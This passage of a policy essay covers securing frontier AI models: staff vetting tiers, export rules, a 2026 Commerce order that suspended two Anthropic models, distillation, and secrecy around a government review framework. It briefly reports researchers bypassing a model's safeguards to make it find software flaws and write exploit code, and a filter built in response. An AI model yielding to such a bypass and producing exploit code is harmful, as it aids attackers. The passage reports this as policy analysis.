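| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for some actions |
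| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also gets stricter with each level. At the lowest level, the company checks criminal records and audits accounts periodically. At the highest, it closely monitors how people use the most sensitive systems and can suspend their access if warning signs appear.

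The draft relies heavily on two-person rules. Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys need approval from two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. At least two authorised people must also be present in the secure spaces at all times. A spy service would then have to recruit two people, or trick one of them, which is harder than recruiting one.

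The National Security Agency adopted similar measures after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who was the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that it had to recognise trusted insiders as a real threat. It began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour. Snowden was an American citizen with a Top Secret clearance, while the Google engineer Ding, whose indictment Aschenbrenner quoted, was a Chinese national without one. The two cases suggest that citizenship and background investigations can't replace controls on what a person can copy.

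Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the most capable states. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law to vet their staff well enough. An unofficial copy of a later version of the control, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, puts a government partnership first, as the option with the strongest assurance, and offers the five private levels as an alternative. Some spies would still get through with the government's help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security.

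California law also restricts private vetting. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character and background, it generally has to tell the person what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. These rules are unsuitable for counterintelligence checks because the employer would generally have to offer a suspected spy a copy of the report.

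Under President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, agencies may offer developers help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rules for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change would make it harder for an employee to challenge a mistake, so a company or agency would need a fair appeals process.

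The draft doesn't settle how to vet foreigners. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists screening standards for non-US citizens and overseas offices among the unresolved issues. A company can interview an engineer's former colleagues in Paris fairly easily, but in some other countries it may have no lawful way to check court or police records, and a hostile government could falsify those records.

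### How many people would need the strictest vetting

Nevo expects the strictest rules to affect only small groups, because most work at a developer doesn't require direct access to the full weights. For example, an engineer improving a chatbot's tone can send requests to the model through software that never reveals its weights. RAND's 2024 report also listed reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems as a priority.

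The draft's rules for buildings could mean that many more people need vetting at SenL-5, the top level, because researchers on the isolated network have to work in secure spaces that only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers on the network, and only the 40 who look after the weights are at SenL-5. If one escort could properly watch ten people, the other 960 would need 96 escorts at SenL-5. The company would have to move dozens more people to that level just to watch their colleagues, and would probably find it simpler to vet most of the researchers at SenL-5.

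The SL5 Task Force may not have intended this. The draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians, which suggests a small group, and the control's later wording covers only unescorted access to weight enclaves. If the final standard makes the same change for buildings, Nevo's estimate becomes much more plausible.

Algorithmic insights are the harder part of the disagreement because, as RAND points out, they also exist in people's memories. Vetting only the people responsible for the weights would not protect those insights, while extending vetting to everyone who knows something valuable would cover much of the research staff, including many of the foreign nationals.

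A citizenship rule would therefore be harder to meet if it had to protect insights rather than only weights. A large developer could probably find 40 citizens to look after its weights, but it could hardly replace every foreign researcher who understands how it trains its models.

### Export rules for a developer's own staff

Export controls can restrict what a developer shares with foreign employees even when nothing is classified. Under the deemed-export rule, giving a foreign person in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an engineer from India, the law treats this much like sending the design to India. The rule doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a green-card holder who can't get a clearance can usually still work with export-controlled technology.

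Companies in other industries have been subject to this rule for decades, and many use a technology control plan, a written procedure that determines who may have access to what. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most export controls, expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An article in Just Security recommends that frontier developers adopt these plans, with light checks for most staff, closer checks for people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, and the most rigorous checks for the few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards.

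AI models make such plans harder to write. An aerospace company knows which drawings are controlled and can record who opens them, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored, for instance when an employee tests whether it will help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends recording employees' prompts and the model's responses. Those logs would contain the sensitive responses, so the company would have to guard them too.

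Screening can use criteria other than nationality. The separate rules for military technology let some companies screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there. These contacts are better evidence of a person's loyalties than nationality is, but they can also mislead, because someone may travel to China every year only to see their parents.

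Some jobs would still need a licence. Exceptions allow certain technology to be shared with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The company has to apply for a licence for each Chinese national and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. For military technology, the policy is to refuse these licences. According to Just Security, developers may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests while still letting them use the models.

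### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

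The letter didn't explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, later reported that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that all the models it tried could write the same demonstration.

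If Anthropic's tests were right, the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the order was a poor response to it. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it says that Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own evidence.

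On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that it did not cover Fable 5. For a few days, therefore, exempt foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

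Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* put the length of the shutdown at 19 days.

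### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick's first message was an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if the published rules don't require one. They are quick because they skip most of the checks that other decisions go through, and they don't alert everyone else to the concern. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

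The law firm Mayer Brown described two legal grounds in the letter. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Such services have an obvious reason to want a model that is good at hacking, but that doesn't clearly justify requiring a licence for someone like a Canadian accountant.

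In the letter, Commerce for the first time treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and using a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 receive answers, while the weights stay on the servers. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power.

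Commerce could reply that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. That argument is reasonable for an answer that explains how to build a controlled device, but it doesn't support a ban on every answer, including recipes and translations. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Because Commerce lifted the requirement within weeks, the courts may never decide whether it did.

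The threat of another letter gives the government influence over developers even without a ruling. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary testing process in the June 2 executive order. On June 26, the day of the second Anthropic letter, another developer, at the government's request, released new models only to a small group of partners. Members of both parties questioned BIS's approach. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to all.

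### Sorting people by nationality

The order showed that a large AI service can't separate its American users from its foreign ones overnight. A developer may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship, and they look much the same for a French student in Boston as for an American one.

Business customers are even harder to check because their software often sends requests to the model automatically, so the developer may see only the company's account and not the employee behind a request. National Law Review advised companies to identify every internal tool and automated agent that might call the two models, and to find out whether foreign employees or contractors could use the models, even indirectly. A company with no foreign offices might still employ a foreign programmer whose editing software sent code to Fable 5.

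Banks already check their customers' identity, and with more time a developer could do the same by asking for passports or requiring business customers to certify who uses the model. This would be practical for a few hundred organisations, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 1% of 200 million users failed an automatic check, the company would have two million cases to review by hand. The second letter avoided most of this work by approving organisations along with their foreign staff, so the government evidently decided that knowing the employer was enough, at least for those partners.

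Identifying foreign employees is much easier, because an employer has to check that each new hire may work in the country. Anthropic cut off its foreign staff's access in June, and for Mythos 5 the cutoff lasted two weeks. There seems to be no public evidence of how much research the company lost. It still built and tested its new filter during the shutdown, so work on the model didn't stop, and it kept its older models. Two weeks is also too short to show what would happen if foreign researchers started to leave.

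The order restricted the use of a model that Anthropic had already trained and released, so it did not test any of the protections that a secure training programme would need. It didn't require Anthropic to move the weights, vet the people who guarded them or isolate a network, and restricting accounts would not have stopped someone with stolen weights from using the model. Anthropic complied at once by switching the product off. A developer in the middle of a training run can't lock out its foreign engineers as easily if they are the ones who know how to keep the run going.

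Just Security cites a report in *The Information* that administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June executive order because the industry objected. Just Security would prefer a published rule with stricter checks for people who have more access. Developers could then plan their teams before training began, instead of learning at short notice that some of their engineers had to stop work.

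## Selling and studying a model that is meant to be secret

A developer with an isolated network and well-vetted staff still has to decide who may use the finished model. Agencies protect a secret report by showing it to as few people as possible, but a model is most valuable when many people use it. A company that sells a model can keep some information about it secret, but not all.

### Weights compared with documents and keys

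Classification works best for documents, because anyone who reads a secret document learns the secret. Someone who reads a printout of model weights learns almost nothing, because the weights are billions of numbers with no visible meaning. They become useful only when a computer runs them, so a company can let millions of people use a model without showing anyone the weights.

In this respect weights are more like a cryptographic key. A bank signs its messages with a secret key, and its customers can check the signatures. With good cryptography, they can't work out the key even from a billion signatures.

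A model reveals more in use than a key does. Each answer shows a little of how the model behaves, and with enough answers a competitor can train another model to behave similarly. Theft is also harder to recover from. A bank can replace a stolen key the same day and stop accepting the old one, but a developer can't disable stolen weights, which keep working on the thief's computers.

Model weights are also harder to redact than documents. An agency can black out one secret paragraph and release the rest of a report, but nobody can remove one dangerous ability from a weights file and be sure that it is gone. The comparison with documents fits algorithmic insights much better, because an engineer who reads a page about a new training method learns the method and can use it elsewhere.

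### From internal use to public sale

Classification best fits a model that its developer uses only internally, because the developer can keep nearly everything about it secret, including its capabilities and even its existence. But the model's output will eventually have to be released outside the company. If a classified model improved the code of a phone app, for example, an official might have to review the code before the company could release it, because classification rules also cover secret information restated in a new form. Agencies could reduce the burden with a guide listing the kinds of output that are never secret, but the guide would be hard to write for a model that can produce almost anything.

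When vetted partners use a model, its weights stay secret, but the partners learn what it can do. Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026 that roughly 100 organisations had approved early access to frontier models. Many of these partners use the models to find and fix security flaws. The fixes have to become public, and attackers can then compare the old and new software to identify the flaws. If the model's findings were classified, a power company might need permission to repair its own software, or at least to tell the supplier about the fault.

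Once the public can buy access to a model, anyone can measure its abilities, including foreign intelligence services, so marking those abilities secret would achieve nothing. Protecting the weights is still worthwhile, because the company can filter a customer's requests and close the account, but has no such control over someone who steals the weights.

| | Used only by its developer | Offered to vetted partners | Sold to the public |
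|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| What the model can do | Secret | Known to the partners | Public |
| Its most dangerous answers | Secret | Some partners see them | Filters block most of them |
| Training methods | Secret, apart from what staff tell others | Secret, though partners may infer some | Secret, though anyone may infer some |
| What officials could usefully classify | Almost everything | Weights, methods and some findings | Weights and methods |

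### Distillation

Distillation lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights. The competitor sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than having the weaker model discover the same skills by trial and error, because a worked solution shows each step, while a failed attempt often shows only that something went wrong.

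Distillation is often harmless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it among the standard ways to make models cheaper and faster to run, and developers regularly distil their own large models into small ones. It becomes a security problem when a rival buys answers from a developer's model and uses them to train its own.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies learned. But it does indicate how little data distillation needs. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the collection would be about 64 gigabytes, or 3% of a two-terabyte weights file. If a limit on outbound data made copying that file take five years, the collection could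 still get out in two months.

The competitor still needs chips, engineers and a good model to start from. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models, but they don't estimate how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek's often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

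Dangerous abilities may be harder to distil than ordinary ones, because a rival can't collect many examples of answers that the developer's filters block. The best public comparison is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by the British and American government AI institutes of Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser component, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated company network, K3 reached the end once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

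The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Outsiders also don't know how Moonshot trained K3, or how much it relied on other companies' models. But if filters keep the most dangerous skills out of rivals' training data, guarding the weights does much more to protect the abilities a developer refuses to sell than those it sells.

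A developer can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, watching for bulk collection of outputs, and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures inconvenience honest customers, and hiding the reasoning also makes the model harder for outside researchers to study. Classifying the weights would not hinder distillation unless officials also restricted sales.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to hold

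For their 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI and security and identified 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight. Most could also be used to steal model weights, but six apply only to insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting a researcher to reveal the insight in conversation. The experts worried most about people, and thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit careless former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

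How hard an insight is to protect depends on how briefly someone can explain it, how many staff need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Selling access to a model can give away insights as well as abilities. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but once one company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, every competitor knows that the approach works.

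Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Some of a company's most important ideas fit in a few sentences, so it can't simply lock them up. The RAND team instead proposed five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each ISL adds measures to those for weights at the corresponding level.

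| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders; private copies of models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, each with its own access list and nondisclosure agreement; no personal devices for research |
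| ISL4 | Most state operations | Encryption between compartments; strict travel rules; planted false information to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the strongest states | Nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

A company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. The researchers give the example of combining fourth-level weight security with ISL2. The first two ISLs are close to normal good practice and cost little. ISL3 begins to interfere with daily work, and ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation operates.

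Compartments stop any single spy from learning all of a company's secrets, but they also prevent researchers from combining ideas. If one team finds a better way to clean training data and another finds an architecture that benefits only from data cleaned that way, neither may know what the other has found. AI tools can also undo the separation, since a coding assistant with access to all of a company's files may show an engineer material from another compartment.

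The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues didn't decide which insights deserve which level, and left open whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread.

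### When staff change employers

When an employee resigns, the company can close their account, take back their laptop and remind them of their legal duties in an exit interview. If its controls have worked, the employee leaves without a copy of the weights. But someone who worked on training methods will still remember them, and knowing which experiments failed could by itself save a competitor months.

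Contracts offer limited help because California, where most American frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids employees who leave from passing on confidential methods, but these are often hard to distinguish from a good engineer's general skill.

Compartments limit the damage from each departure. If a company spreads ten important methods evenly across five compartments, a departing researcher knows two instead of ten. The company could also pay departing researchers to stay out of the industry for six months, which would help with insights that competitors are about to discover anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years.

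If an insight were classified, an engineer who knew it would have to keep it secret in every later job and could face criminal penalties for disclosing it. A new employer would have to make sure the engineer didn't use the insight, but would not be allowed to know what it was. If the employer had reached the same insight independently, that discovery would also be secret under a born-secret law like the one for nuclear weapons.

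Some insights make models both safer and more capable. The RAND researchers' example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They point out that anyone who had stolen it before publication could have improved both the usefulness and the alignment of every later model they trained. Researchers published it in 2017, and other developers could then make the same improvements. If officials had classified it as a strategic advantage, its safety benefits would have spread much more slowly.

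### What outsiders would lose

Independent researchers often need more access than customers get. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Researchers have to examine every step the agent took. If the model were classified, they would probably lose this detailed access first, and any who kept it would need permission to publish. Other scientists then couldn't repeat their work or find errors in it.

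Secrecy would also make it harder for courts to decide lawsuits over a model. Suppose a hospital sues a developer because a model corrupted its patient records. Internal tests might show that the developer knew about the fault, but if those tests were classified, the government could ask the judge to exclude them under the state secrets privilege. Judges sometimes dismiss a whole case when it can't proceed without secret evidence.

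Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but they can't repeat it to voters, and their staff need clearances. State legislators, who wrote the only American frontier AI laws in force, aren't entitled to this access.

Foreign partners already depend on decisions made in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski write that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open models in reserve. A classified model would be even harder to share, since only governments with suitable intelligence agreements could receive it. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators warned in August that unpredictable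 restrictions could push customers at home and abroad towards Chinese models.

With all these groups shut out, a few executives and officials would know what the most capable models can do and decide what everyone else hears about them. The classification order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but people without access can rarely tell when officials break that rule.

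### Ways to let some outsiders in

The government could use evaluators with security clearances to test secret models. They could see everything relevant, including intelligence about who is trying to steal the model, but Congress would have to give them money and independence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will affect its findings.

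Clearances also exclude foreign researchers and take months. An alternative for commercial models is a secure room at the developer's site, where outside auditors can test the model and study its inner workings but can't take the weights away. American patent courts have long used a similar arrangement, in which experts for one company inspect the other's source code on a computer with no network connection. A secure room protects weights better than training methods, because auditors will remember any method they read about. The developer could limit their access to what they need to test the model's behaviour.

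The company would still control who could enter a secure room. The Associated Press noted that developers can restrict what independent evaluators see or stop working with them. The room would be much more useful if the law gave auditors a right to enter it and to publish their conclusions after a security review with a fixed deadline.

The government can also publish the threshold for a review and keep the test methods secret. Michelle De Mooy, a governance consultant, proposed this in Tech Policy Press. Export rules have long stated which encryption key lengths are controlled, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without revealing the test questions. Keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training their models on them.

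The precedent is imperfect because any company can count the bits in an encryption key, but a developer can't check its own score on a secret hacking test that only the government can run. De Mooy suggested adding a public screen based on computing power or capability, which would at least tell developers in advance whether to expect a review. She also wanted yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Publishing the screen and these figures wouldn't help someone break into a computer, and neither did the scores that the British and American institutes published for Kimi K3.

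### The unpublished review framework

The federal government hasn't followed this approach with its own framework for reviewing frontier models. The June 2026 executive order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for review, but not the voluntary framework built around them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials finished the framework by the start of August and went over it with invited companies. The White House then decided not to release it, leaving other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

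Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages. They were almost entirely blacked out, but they confirmed that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

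The next answer, on October 30, was more informative. The government withheld all 30 records it had found but had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the list. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI companies identifying the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The remaining record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on the framework's legal authority.

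The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so officials are in effect claiming that at least part of the framework is classified. They gave another reason for withholding the partner lists, which is that the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

One detail of the framework has become public through the press. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Outsiders still don't know which models it covers, how the government chooses partners or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that it is unclear whether companies may share a model with foreign governments during the review.

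Conner made his fullest criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argued that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. OpenAI limited its June launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited for the administration's approval before releasing the model to everyone. Conner also imagined the government secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. He offered no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public can't rule it out without a published list of partners.

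More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

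In a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that the process was meant to protect critical infrastructure and the government's own networks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review of his company's Astra model "productive". OpenAI took part in the process, so his comment is weak evidence of how it looks to a developer that wasn't invited.

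A Semafor columnist offered a better defence. He thought the government had no mature safety standard to hide, and that the reviews were really meant to give it a head start in learning what new models can do. That could help it both hack and defend against hacking, work that governments normally keep private. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also argued that the order had value, because a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous would be a good foundation for binding rules later.

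These arguments justify keeping the test questions and results secret, at least until defenders have fixed the flaws a model finds. They are much weaker reasons to hide how long a review can last or how a company can appeal. The government may also have good reason to withhold some partners' names, since attackers might target an organisation they knew had early access to a powerful hacking tool. It could still publish how it chooses partners.

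The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Officials say they can't do this for any of the 60 pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim as of early November. A judge can test the claim by reading the seven-page framework in private, and can order the government to release whatever doesn't need to be secret.
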